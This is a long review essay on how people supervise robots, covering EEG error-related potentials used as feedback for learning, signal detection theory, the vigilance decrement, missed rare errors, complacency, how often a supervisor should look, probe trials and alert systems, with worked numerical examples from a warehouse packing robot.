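A patient who needs 25 minutes of calibration before using a robot arm may decide not to use it. In *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015) found a way to skip this step. Eight people watched a cursor on a five-by-five grid and judged its moves as they happened, while the program learned both where the target was and how to read their judgements from their brain signals.

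The method relies on the target being in one of 25 squares. When the cursor moves left, the brain response is to a correct move if the target is on the left and to a wrong move if it is on the right. The program assumes each of the 25 squares in turn to be the target and labels every response to match. When the assumed target is the true one, the responses labelled "wrong" resemble each other and differ from those labelled "correct". For most other squares, the labels mix the two kinds of response, so a classifier trained on some of the labelled responses predicts the remaining labels badly.

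Squares in opposite corners are hard to tell apart because exchanging them reverses the labels. The responses still fall into two distinct groups, but the grouping doesn't show which one means "wrong". It helps that the cursor can also indicate that it has arrived, which is right in only one square, and that wrong actions evoke stronger signals on average.

The cursor needed an average of 165 actions to find the first target, or about nine minutes without breaks, and about 60 for each later one. In 500 actions, it reached an average of 6.9 correct targets and 1.5 wrong ones. Iturrate and colleagues used the same recordings to simulate an ordinary calibration, which took about 200 of the 500 actions. In the remaining actions, the simulated cursor reached an average of 4.0 correct targets and 0.1 wrong ones. Skipping calibration produced more successes, but 18% of the targets the cursor reached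 were wrong, compared with 2% in the simulation. That error rate may be acceptable for a cursor but not for a robot arm holding a hot drink.

Results also varied widely between people. For one person the cursor reached 16 correct targets and two wrong ones, and for another it reached two of each. The user must keep the same target in mind until the cursor arrives. If they change their mind halfway, the labels become inconsistent and the program may learn to misread the signals.

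### Robots that learned from live viewers

Other researchers gave robots harder tasks, with mixed results. In a 2018 experiment by Schiatti and colleagues, according to Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, eight people watched a robot move over a grid of 25 positions. The robot first learned routes to two targets and then had to work out which one the person wanted. The program read only about 60% of the person's judgements correctly, but between 60% and 80% of the robot's steps were right while it was identifying the target.

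Akinola and colleagues (2020) used ErrPs to help a simulated robot drive around obstacles to a goal. The robot received a large reward for arriving, a large penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every other move. A robot that starts by moving at random rarely reaches the goal, so it rarely receives the large reward and has little to learn from. Seven people judged the robot's moves live, and a neural network learned to predict their judgements. The robot followed these predictions at first and later relied on the ordinary rewards alone. It learned better than a robot without human help and about as well as one that used a more detailed reward formula.

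However, Akinola and colleagues reported results for only five of the seven people, because the program couldn't read the others' signals well enough. The results therefore apply only to people with readable signals, and a patient can't know in advance whether theirs will be readable. The robot also learned from ErrPs only at the start, and then learned from the written rewards.

Luo and colleagues had less success. Twelve people watched simulated bodies, such as a running cheetah, learn to move. The program recognised about 70% of the errors, similar to the rate in the arm task, and learned a reward function from its readings. For every person and every body, the result was worse than when people deliberately answered questions about the movements. Judging a running body is harder than judging a single step on a panel, which may explain part of the difference.

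### Robots that learned from old recordings

In two studies from 2025, nobody watched the simulated arms while they learned to handle objects among obstacles, so the studies may not take the method as far as they seem to.

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) trained a robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. The human verdicts came from earlier EEG recordings of 12 people. A neural network estimated the probability p that a recording contained an error-related potential (ErrP), and the arm received a reward of 1 − p, along with rewards for success and penalties for collisions.

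In the last third of training, the arm with EEG feedback succeeded in 39% of attempts. An arm trained only with rewards for success and penalties for collisions never succeeded, while one also rewarded by a formula for following a good path succeeded in 54%. Kim and colleagues call the results with EEG comparable to those with the formula, but success varied so much between runs that the difference is hard to judge.

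Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same recordings with a seven-joint arm and varied how much the brain signal counted:

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

If the program can't determine whether a recording contains an ErrP, p is close to 0.5 and the brain signal adds almost nothing. The arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without brain signals, 37% with α at 0.3, and 14% with α at 0.5. Kim and colleagues suggest that a large α amplifies the noise in the signal and makes the arm too cautious. But in the can task, the largest weight they tried, 0.7, worked best. The two tests used different reward formulas, so neither gives a general rule for how heavily to weight brain signals.

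A more serious problem is that the recordings have no clear relation to the arm's movements. In Ehrlich and Cheng's experiment, which produced the recordings, people pressed a key to indicate a direction and watched a real robot turn its head that way or another, according to Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues. They never saw the simulated arm. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* describes feeding the recordings to the program one after another, but gives no rule for matching them to what the arm did.

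If the recordings were played in an order unrelated to the arm's movements, they contained no judgement of the arm, and any benefit must have had another cause. If the program instead played the recording of an error whenever the arm moved badly, some formula must already have decided which movements were bad, and the recordings added only realistic mistakes in reading the brain signals. In neither case did a person's judgement teach the arm, so the studies can at most show how well a learning method copes with unreliable judgements.

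### People with motor disabilities

Most of these experiments used healthy volunteers, although people who can't move well are the most likely to need the method. In *Single-Trial Classification of Error-Related Potentials in People with Motor Disabilities*, Usama, Niazi and colleagues (2022) looked for ErrPs in ten people with cerebral palsy, eight with an amputation and 25 who had had a stroke. The participants attempted or imagined 300 to 400 movements of a hand or foot. After each one, a screen showed a green tick or, 30% of the time, a red cross. The symbol supposedly showed whether a computer had recognised the movement correctly, but the computer wasn't reading their movements.

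A neural network could tell ticks from crosses using the brain responses, with an accuracy of 84% for people with cerebral palsy, 87% for people with an amputation and 85% for people who had had a stroke. This is at least as good as most results with healthy people, but the conditions were favourable. Usama and colleagues analysed the recordings afterwards and first removed the noisy ones, on average 15% to 22% of the total, depending on the group. A live system that discarded noisy recordings would lose the person's verdicts on those actions.

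The network may have detected the visual difference between a red cross and a green tick as well as the participants' awareness of an error. For people with cerebral palsy, it reached 78% even with electrodes at the back of the head, above the areas that process vision. Usama and colleagues suggest instead that this is because an ErrP spreads over the whole scalp.

Chavarriaga and colleagues report a more practical test with a brain-controlled speller. Six patients took part, five with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, and one with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Correcting letters with ErrPs gave the patients an extra 0.37 bits per selection, compared with 0.73 for healthy people of similar age and 0.44 for a younger healthy group.

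In the closest case to teaching a machine, Roset and colleagues used ErrPs to teach a program to recognise whether a person was trying to open or close a hand. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues report an accuracy of 64.2% for a person with a spinal cord injury and 68.8% for a healthy person. With only one person in each condition, the difference is weak evidence about the effect of spinal injuries. Neither this experiment nor the speller test had a patient teach a robot arm by judging its moves.

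Patients would also need the system to work day after day. Chavarriaga and colleagues cite experiments in which a program read ErrPs just as well several months after calibration. Usama and colleagues, however, found that their kind of neural network worked poorly on another day or with another person. Illness may also change the signals. Usama and colleagues suggest that people who don't expect to succeed at a movement may respond less strongly when a computer reports a failure.

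### Surprise or error

An ErrP may reflect surprise at an action rather than a judgement that it was wrong. Wrong actions are also rare in most experiments, and the brain responds to rare events even when nothing has gone wrong. One such response, the P300, follows a rare stimulus that matters to the person. Brain-controlled spellers use it to find the letter a user is waiting for. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues note that the recordings of people watching the robot's head contain a pair of peaks that also follows rare stimuli.

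Researchers have tested this by making errors common. According to Chavarriaga and colleagues, ErrPs still appeared when 40% or 50% of the actions were wrong, though they were weaker. The arm task gives further evidence, because the program read the verdicts about equally well throughout each run, even though the share of wrong moves changed. The arm moved at random at first, so about half its moves were wrong and neither kind was rare. Wrong moves became less frequent as it learned.

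But an event can be common and still unexpected. Someone who presses the left key may expect the cursor to go left every time, even if it has gone the wrong way half the time. A better test would include unexpected right actions, such as a sudden but sensible detour, and expected wrong ones, such as bumping the same table at every pass. If people's brains responded to the detour and not to the bump, the signal would reflect surprise rather than error.

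This matters most when a clumsy robot starts to improve. If its first good move surprises the user and the program mistakes the brain's response for an ErrP, the robot learns to avoid that move. The arm's success suggests that this didn't happen often enough to stop it from learning. A robot that mostly behaves well is less likely to surprise the user with a good move, but the user's brain may stop responding to its familiar faults.

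### Attention and blinking

Chavarriaga and colleagues report that the ErrP is weaker when people only watch a device than when they control it. This is a drawback for supervision by evaluation, in which the person only watches. The 12 volunteers still produced usable signals while watching, but they were young, knew they were in an experiment, and judged only 100 moves at a time.

The program treats the absence of an ErrP as "right", so if the user looks away, it may approve every move the user doesn't see. If the user had two buttons instead, they would press neither, and the system could register that a verdict was missing. A designer could reduce the risk of false approvals by using a camera to check whether the user is looking at the robot and discarding the reading if not. The camera wouldn't detect a user who was looking at the robot but thinking about something else.

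Blinks and eye movements produce voltages that can disturb the recording, so Iturrate and colleagues asked their volunteers to save them for breaks. In the experiment without calibration, a break came after every ten actions, so volunteers had to go about half a minute without blinking. The 500 actions took about 27 minutes but the whole session lasted about 50, and few people would want to use a robot arm this way all day.

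It may be possible to relax this rule. Ferrez and Millán discarded no recordings because of blinks or muscle activity, and still recognised about 80% of the errors. But their three volunteers were sitting at a screen, and someone using a robot arm to eat lunch will chew, talk and look around.

### Separate moves and continuous ones

All these readings are easier when the robot moves in separate steps, because the steps show the program when to look for a response. The arm on the panel had four preset moves and paused between them. The user never judged what any single joint did, so the task was easier than the arm's seven joints made it look.

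When a robot moves continuously, the program has no obvious moment to start looking for an ErrP. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe an experiment in which the program searched overlapping stretches of EEG while a small robot drove around an arena. When the program detected an ErrP, the robot stopped for a second and chose another target. The robot reached its goals in 60 and 121 seconds, but only one person took part. Electrodes placed directly on the brain require surgery but give a clearer signal, and Chavarriaga and colleagues report that these electrodes can detect errors during continuous movement to within several hundred milliseconds.

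Another solution is to add a visible event that marks the moment to judge, such as a light that shows how long the arm has moved. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that programs could read ErrPs in such tasks, but less accurately than in tasks with separate steps. Using ErrPs only to choose among stored policies would also help, because the user would judge a few complete movements instead of thousands of small ones, but the robot could do only what it had already learned.

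### A verdict the user doesn't choose to give

An ErrP is involuntary, so even if the program reads it perfectly, the user may disagree with it a moment later. Suppose the arm moves up to avoid a vase, and the user notices the vase only after a second. By then the program has read the brain response and may have recorded "wrong". The user now approves of the detour but has no way to say so. In the wine-glass experiment, people rejected more passes during the movement than afterwards, and an ErrP comes earlier than most deliberate answers.

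The user also can't decline to answer. The program may be unable to classify a signal confidently, but this is different from the user being unsure whether the arm did well. The user also can't stop the robot from using a response that had another cause, such as a door slamming just as the arm moved.

Involuntary responses spare the user effort, and they also seem to reflect what matters to the person. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that the response to people's own mistakes is stronger when the mistake is important and when they are aware of it. For comfort, an immediate reaction may be the right thing for the robot to learn from. If a user tenses up whenever the arm passes close to their face, the arm should probably keep its distance, even if the user would, on reflection, call the movement safe.

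Immediate reactions are less suitable for judging rules or risks, which often depend on facts the user has to think about. These reactions may also not show how serious a mistake was. The early experiment in which two people's signals distinguished large errors from small ones has proved hard to repeat. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe a later test in which four people watched a robot arm reach for coloured areas that stood for the target, a small error or a large one. The program could tell errors from correct movements with 80% accuracy, but it couldn't tell large errors from small ones.

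A user who can still make one deliberate signal, such as a slight finger movement, could use it to cancel a wrong reading before the robot learns from it. This would take some effort, but only when the user noticed an error. To let the user notice errors, the robot would have to show each reading on a screen or announce it with a sound, which would give the user one more thing to monitor.

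## Watching for rare errors and looking only at intervals

The volunteers who taught the robot arm watched it for only a few minutes at a time, and at first it was often wrong. A warehouse supervisor may watch a packing robot for a whole shift in which almost everything goes right. For the fourth premise to hold, the supervisor's verdicts must stay reliable whether they watch for hours or look up only now and then.

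### Sensitivity and the threshold for saying "wrong"

Calling a wrong action right is a miss, and calling a right action wrong is a false alarm. Signal detection theory explains both mistakes by the person's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong actions from right ones, and their threshold, which is how bad an action must look before they object. National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of monitoring research, written with tank crews in mind, points out that either can cause a miss. The person may not have noticed the error, or may have suspected it but been too cautious to report it.

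The theory treats the impression an action makes as a number. Suppose right actions average 0 for how bad they look, wrong actions average d′, and both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The supervisor says "wrong" whenever the number exceeds a threshold c. Then

share of wrong actions caught = Φ(d′ − c)

share of right actions rejected = Φ(−c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

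A supervisor who catches 90% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of good actions has a sensitivity d′ of 2.93 and a threshold of 1.64. If they raise the threshold to 2.33, they reject only 1% of good actions but catch only 73% of errors. If they lower it to 1.28, they catch 95% of errors but reject 10% of good actions. To reduce both kinds of mistake, they need greater sensitivity, which might come from a better camera angle or more knowledge of the task.

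### Why most objections to a reliable robot are mistaken

How far one can trust an objection also depends on the base rate of errors, the share of the robot's actions that are in fact wrong. If b is the base rate, h the share of errors the supervisor catches and f the share of good actions they reject, then

share of objections that are correct = b × h / [b × h + (1 − b) × f].

The table applies this to 1,000 actions by a clumsy robot, which gets 20% of them wrong, and 1,000 by a reliable one, which gets 1% wrong. It compares the supervisor described above with a brain-signal program that correctly judges 75% of good actions and 75% of bad ones.

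| | Errors caught | Good actions rejected | Objections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, clumsy robot | 180 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 82% |
| Supervisor, reliable robot | 9 of 10 | about 50 of 990 | 15% |
| Brain-signal program, clumsy robot | 150 of 200 | 200 of 800 | 43% |
| Brain-signal program, reliable robot | 7.5 of 10 on average | about 248 of 990 | 3% |

The supervisor judges equally well in both cases. Most of the supervisor's objections to the reliable robot's actions are mistaken because there are 99 good actions to misjudge for every bad one. Approvals are much more trustworthy, since only about one in 940 approved actions is wrong.

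If every objection cancels an action, the supervisor of the reliable robot cancels about 50 good actions to prevent nine bad ones. That is worthwhile only if a bad action does more than 5.5 times as much harm as cancelling a good one. With the brain-signal program, the threshold is 33 times.

Teaching is less sensitive to the base rate. With rewards of +1 and −1, this supervisor's verdicts average +0.9 for a good action and −0.8 for a bad one, however rare the bad one is, so the robot can tell them apart once it has collected enough verdicts on each. But the supervisor seldom gets to judge an error that occurs once in 1,000 actions, so the robot learns slowly about the errors that remain.

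A supervisor who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should object less readily to a reliable robot. In the theory, the threshold that costs least is

c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − b)/b × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)].

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold for this supervisor is 1.94 with the clumsy robot and 3.03 with the reliable one. At those thresholds, the supervisor would catch 84% of the clumsy robot's errors but only 46% of the reliable robot's. Missing more than half of the reliable robot's errors is reasonable in that case, because a lower threshold would add more false alarms than it prevented misses. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold with the reliable robot is 1.46, at which the supervisor catches 93% of errors and rejects 7% of good actions. Supervisors have to guess where to set the threshold if their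 company doesn't tell them how bad each mistake is.

### What happens during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more and more submarines as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he devised a simulated display called the Clock Test. A pointer moved round a dial in equal steps, and the observer had to report the occasional double step. According to the National Academies Press review, detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* reports a fall of 15% in half an hour for a monotonous task.

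Many later experiments found the same decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15. The volunteers in the arm task finished each run of 100 moves before most of this decline would normally occur, so their results are weak evidence of how well anyone could judge the arm for a whole afternoon.

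A detection rate can fall even when people are still just as able to tell errors from good actions. Suppose the warehouse supervisor starts by catching 90% of errors and rejecting 5% of good actions, and half an hour later catches only 80% of errors. If the supervisor's threshold for objecting has risen and sensitivity is unchanged, they now reject only 1.9% of good actions. For every 1,000 actions by the reliable robot, they miss one more error but make about 31 fewer needless objections. If sensitivity has fallen instead, and they still reject 5% of good actions, they miss one more error without making fewer needless objections.

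According to the review, many studies found that observers raised their threshold for reporting a signal rather than becoming less sensitive to it, perhaps because they learned how rare the signals were. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals, fast events or a heavy memory load. A company that counts only its supervisors' misses can't tell whether their sensitivity fell or their threshold rose, so it can't tell whether they need a rest or clearer instructions.

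Several features of the task make watching harder, and a robot's designer can change some of them:

- People miss brief signals more often than lasting ones, and detection improves as a signal lasts longer, up to about four seconds. A robot that holds an object still for a few seconds after gripping it gives the supervisor a better chance of noticing a bad grip.
- People detect signals more slowly and less accurately when more ordinary events surround them, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. Speeding up a robot therefore makes it harder to supervise.
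- Observers do worse when events come at irregular times, because they can't rest between them.
- Comparing two things on a screen takes less out of people than comparing one thing with a standard they have to remember. The supervisor will find it easier to check a mug against a picture of the order than against an order they read a minute ago.

The evidence on watching several things at once is contradictory. In one experiment with three displays, performance declined from the first signal. Other experiments used 6 to 36 sources of signals and found little or no decline over several hours. People still missed signals throughout those experiments, so a supervisor's performance can be steady without being good enough.

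### Why watching is tiring

Psychologists used to think that watching for rare events was easy, and that people did it badly because it was too dull to keep them alert. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviews the evidence against this view. People report a high workload, which rises as the task becomes more demanding. Blood flow in the brain, measured by ultrasound, changes as their performance declines. They also become less engaged and more distressed during the task, especially if it is difficult.

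Several of the studies measured workload with NASA-TLX, the questionnaire also used for the arm task. The National Academies Press review reports that sustained watching scored at the upper end of the scale, and generally higher than mental arithmetic or memory search. In one experiment it describes, reported fatigue rose by 120% in 40 minutes. A supervisor who presses a button once an hour may therefore be working harder than someone doing mental arithmetic, which is a problem for the second premise, that judging demands less than controlling.

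Researchers still disagree about the cause of the decline. Helton and Russell (2015) describe two main explanations, that watching uses up limited mental resources and that it is too monotonous. If people are overloaded, they need breaks. Extra work might help if they are bored, but it could also draw their attention away from the robot.

### Rare errors in a picture that stays on the screen

Mackworth's observers had to catch a brief movement, whereas a supervisor who inspects photographs of packed boxes can look at each one for as long as they like. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for radiologists, who examine lasting images for breast cancer. Only three or four of every thousand women screened have it.

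*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people search very inaccurately when the target is rarely present. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one display in ten contains one. The same paper gives miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity is probably not the only cause of these misses, since tumours and hidden weapons are hard to see even when people expect them.

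People may miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon, since "nothing there" is nearly always correct. They may also want more evidence before they report a target, or pay less attention to objects that resemble it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, giving a supervisor longer to inspect each photograph won't help much, because the supervisor may spend the extra time thinking about something else.

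The rarity of each kind of error matters, as well as the rarity of errors overall. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* examined the effect of item rarity in millions of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the data came from game players who looked for 78 illegal items. Thirty of these items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted them in 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of this difference may be because certain items were harder to recognise.

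In the warehouse, crooked lids might account for most errors, while the robot puts two dangerous chemicals in the same box only once in 2,000 orders. A supervisor could become very good at spotting crooked lids and still miss the chemical errors. The overall detection rate would look reassuring because it would mostly measure how well the supervisor spots the lids.

### Trusting a robot that is usually right

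People also monitor a machine less carefully when they have come to rely on it, which researchers call complacency. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A supervisor who does paperwork while watching the packing robot is therefore more likely to become complacent than one who only watches.

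Reliability may also affect how well people catch a robot's failures when they have no other work. Participants in the coloured-shapes experiment had none, and they missed a larger share of the good robot's failures than of the poor robot's, if the paper did swap two of its figures. But even the good robot failed far more often than a useful warehouse robot could.

A reliable robot with an inattentive supervisor can still do less damage than a clumsy robot with an attentive one. Suppose that in 1,000 actions the clumsy robot makes 200 errors and its supervisor catches 90% of them, while the reliable robot makes 10 errors and its supervisor catches half. That leaves 20 uncorrected errors for the clumsy robot and five for the reliable one. Complacency is more worrying if the few remaining errors are the most harmful, or if a company has removed other safeguards because it expects the supervisor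 to catch everything.

### How often a supervisor should look

A supervisor can look at a reliable robot less often without making a mistake, as long as they still look often enough. Senders (1964), in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller of Multidegree of Freedom Systems*, provided a basis for judging how often is enough by pointing out that people can look at only one place at a time. Someone who monitors several instruments therefore samples each one, even when monitoring without a break.

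Communications engineers have a theorem that a signal with no fluctuation faster than W cycles per second can be reconstructed from slightly more than 2W regular samples per second. A supervisor following a gauge that takes at least 20 seconds to rise and fall would need to look about every ten seconds, and could look at slower gauges less often. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, reported that their experiments, taken together, strongly supported their simple theories of how often and how long people look at each source of information. They also suggested that the wait before the next look should depend on what the last one showed. If the robot's arm was close to a glass, for instance, the supervisor should look back sooner.

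This theory works for things that change smoothly, such as temperature. But a robot's errors are often sudden. A mug can slip, fall and roll out of view between two looks.

Suppose the supervisor looks at the robot once a minute, and each error is visible for ten seconds. The supervisor will see one error in six on average, because an error must begin in the ten seconds before a look to be seen. To see every error, the supervisor would have to look every ten seconds. An error that lasts, such as a mug left on the table, will still be visible at the next look, which comes 30 seconds later on average and a minute later at most.

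These figures assume that the supervisor recognises every error in view. If they recognise only 90%, they catch 15% of the ten-second errors instead of about 17%, and lasting errors go unnoticed for about 37 seconds on average. The delay will be longer if whatever made the supervisor overlook the mug, such as a shadow, is still there at the next look.

A supervisor who looks at regular intervals can also miss a whole kind of error. If the robot takes exactly a minute to pack a box, a supervisor who looks once a minute may always see it closing the lid and never see it gripping a mug. Looking at random times avoids this. With random looks that average one a minute, the supervisor would still catch about 15% of ten-second errors, but a lasting error would go unnoticed for a minute on average, compared with half a minute for regular looks.

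*On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for finding the wait between looks that has the highest net benefit. It assumes that the supervisor resets the machine's controls at each look using the best information available. Before each look, the procedure estimates how much the look is likely to improve the supervisor's decisions, averaged over everything they might see. A supervisor who looks too often learns little each time, and one who waits too long leaves the machine running on outdated settings.

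A simplified calculation for lasting errors shows how this works. If T is the number of minutes between looks, k the cost of a look, n the number of errors per hour and m the cost of each minute an error goes unnoticed, then

cost per hour = 60k / T + n × m × T / 2

and the cheapest interval is T = √(120k / (n × m)).

Suppose each look takes the supervisor five seconds, the robot makes two lasting errors an hour, and each minute of delay in noticing an error adds 30 seconds of clearing up. The supervisor should look about every 3.2 minutes. If the robot becomes four times as reliable, the best interval only doubles, to 6.3 minutes. Each remaining error then goes unnoticed for about twice as long, even though the supervisor is still looking at the best interval.

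Because a supervisor who only gives verdicts can't change the machine's settings, as Sheridan's can, each look is worth less to them, unless a verdict of "wrong" at least makes the robot stop or try something else.

When Sheridan and Rouse asked people to predict a randomly varying signal, they found that people tended to avoid long intervals even when these were best. This seems to conflict with studies of complacency, in which people monitor too little, but people in those studies also have other tasks competing for their attention.

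Occasional checks are better for measuring a robot's reliability than for preventing accidents. If a supervisor checks 300 randomly chosen actions and all are correct, the supervisor can be about 95% confident that the robot's error rate is below 1%. A supervisor who recognises only 90% of errors needs about 330 checks for the same confidence. A robot can also learn from verdicts on a sample of its actions, as long as the program doesn't treat unchecked actions as approved.

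### The time it takes to catch up

A supervisor who looks up can't judge immediately, because attention takes time to move. This delay has been left out of the examples so far. Senders and colleagues cite an old experiment by Merkel in which people took 187 milliseconds to react when there was one possible signal and 622 milliseconds when there were ten.

A supervisor who returns to the packing table has to recall the order, find out what is already in the box and understand what the robot is trying to do, which is much more work than identifying which of ten signals appeared. For example, putting a pan into the box is fine if the box is empty but not if it contains a mug, which may already be hidden under the padding.

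Suppose it takes five seconds to recover this context. If the supervisor looks once a minute, catching up takes a twelfth of their time, and a lasting error goes unnoticed for 35 seconds on average instead of 30. If they look every ten seconds, catching up could take half their time, although they would have less to catch up on. Context matters even more when an alert calls the supervisor back. If the alert comes ten seconds before a mug falls, the supervisor has only five seconds left to judge the situation and stop the robot.

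A good display can shorten this delay by showing the order, a list of what is already in the box and the last few seconds of video. But the supervisor still has to go suddenly from having almost nothing to do to acting at once, which is difficult. The National Academies Press review found very little research on how such a change affects attention, but concluded from that research that it could make people considerably less vigilant.

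### Adding test errors

The most promising way to help supervisors catch rare errors is to show them errors more often. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with 102 students who searched for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. A T was present in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. For about half the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among the ordinary ones in one part of the experiment. Each extra display contained a T, which the program pointed out after the student answered. This raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%.

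The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. For the other students, a single block of 50 extra displays, half containing a T, worked about as well. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from how often the T seemed to appear rather than from the feedback. When people searched for two different letters, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays.

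Airports already do something similar. Their X-ray machines insert pictures of guns or explosives into the images of travellers' bags, and screeners who miss too many have to undergo more training. A warehouse could insert recordings of past failures into the supervisor's video. If the robot gets 1% of its actions wrong, adding 100 recorded errors for every 1,000 real actions would make errors 10% of what the supervisor sees. The program would have to withhold the verdicts on these recordings from the robot, or the robot would learn from actions it had not just taken.

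These recordings would also show what share of errors each supervisor catches, and a program needs this figure if it treats verdicts as evidence. But the recordings would help only with errors that somebody had thought to include. Supervisors who often saw recordings of crooked lids might get no better at noticing dangerous chemicals. A moving robot is also much harder to judge than a letter on a screen.

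*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. The bursts also increased false alarms in their experiments, but Becker and colleagues did not find this increase. If the false alarm rate rose by one percentage point, there would be about ten more false alarms for every 1,000 actions by the reliable robot, as many as the errors it makes.

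Other ways of making people search more thoroughly have mostly failed. As Becker and colleagues recount, people still missed rare targets when an eye tracker showed them where they hadn't looked, when the program made them wait before answering, and when they saw half the items at a time. Having two people search gave mixed results.

Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target worked better, because they no longer missed more targets when targets were rare. A warehouse could similarly ask which of 20 packed boxes looked worst. But when other researchers then asked people whether the item they had picked was a target, people again missed more targets when targets were rare. The method therefore produces useful comparisons but doesn't fix right-or-wrong verdicts.

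*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards made people faster and more accurate at finding rare targets than equal rewards did. But how often a target appeared affected people's searches more than its reward did.

### Breaks, practice and replay

Mackworth found that breaks, feedback and shorter periods of watching all improved performance. The National Academies Press review also describes an experiment in which soldiers on simulated sentry duty watched for pop-up targets for three hours. The soldiers became slower to detect the targets, and their mood changed from vigour to fatigue. The researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. Since much of the decline in performance on laboratory tasks comes in the first 15 minutes, 20 or 30 minutes may be a better limit for supervising a robot.

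Rotating supervisors would let each one rest without leaving the robot unwatched. The evidence on shorter watch periods supports this only indirectly, because a replacement arrives without knowing what has been happening at the table. The two supervisors could overlap for a minute so the newcomer can catch up. Rest between shifts also matters. In a simulated radar task, people's detection rate fell from 100% to 70% as their time without sleep rose from 6 to 66 hours.

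Practice can also help. In one experiment, people trained for several hundred trials until they detected a signal almost automatically, and their performance then held steady throughout a session. People who begin with frequent signals do better once signals become rare. New supervisors could therefore start with recordings of a robot that makes frequent errors. This should work best for errors that always look much the same, such as a crooked lid.

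Replay lets a supervisor see what happened while they were looking away. At six times normal speed, they could watch a minute of video in ten seconds. But an error that was visible for ten seconds would then appear for only 1.7 seconds, so they would be more likely to miss it.

A second look doesn't recover everything that the first one missed. In the experiment in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people saw the same displays twice. In one type of display, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. Some targets are harder for people to notice, and replaying the same video won't change that, though a different camera angle might. People also sometimes notice an error just after they have pressed "right", and an undo button is a simpler remedy for that kind of mistake.

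*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes another established way to prevent complacency, which is to give the operator control of the machine from time to time. This may suit a warehouse worker who can operate the robot, but it is no use to a paralysed person who can't. It also means that the operator stops supervising by judgement alone, at least for a while.

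### Alerts

An automatic alert can direct the supervisor's attention to the few actions that need it. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the reliable robot's errors and raises a false alert for 5% of its good actions. In 1,000 actions, it raises about 58 alerts, of which nine are justified. If the supervisor judges only the flagged actions, with the same accuracy as the detector, they catch about eight of the ten errors and wrongly object to two or three good actions. About 77% of their objections are correct, compared with 15% when they judged every action.

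The supervisor misses about one more error this way than by watching constantly, but examines only 6% of the robot's actions. Errors make up about 15% of the actions they see instead of 1%, which should reduce the tendency to miss rare targets. A supervisor who watched constantly would probably not keep catching 90% of errors for long.

This calculation depends on the detector and the supervisor making mistakes independently. If the arm hides a broken mug from the camera, both may miss it. The detector also has to be fairly accurate. One that was right only 75% of the time would raise about 255 alerts in 1,000 actions, and only seven or eight would be justified. A supervisor who had checked dozens of false alerts in a row might stop taking them seriously. People notice an alert more easily when it uses sound as well as light.

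A supervisor who responds only to alerts has to trust that no alert means no error, so they can become complacent again, this time about the detector. Inserting a few recorded errors without an alert, or having the supervisor check some randomly chosen actions, would show how many errors the detector was missing. If the robot raises the alerts, it must also be able to detect when its judgement is in doubt.

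## When the robot decides when to ask

An alert system can use the robot's own estimate of how likely its next action is to be wrong. When the estimate passes a threshold, the robot asks a person and does something safe until the answer arrives. Nobody has to watch it the rest of the time. For example, if an order lists only "mug" and the bin holds a blue one and a navy one, the packing robot can hold its arm still until the supervisor replies.

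The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. If p is the chance that the action is wrong, m the cost of a mistake and k the cost of a question, and if the person always answers correctly, the robot should ask when

p × m > k.

Suppose a wrong mug costs $10 to replace and a question takes 50 cents' worth of the supervisor's time. The robot should then ask whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 5%. If the item is a chemical that could do $10,000 of damage in the wrong box, the robot should ask whenever that chance exceeds 0.005%.

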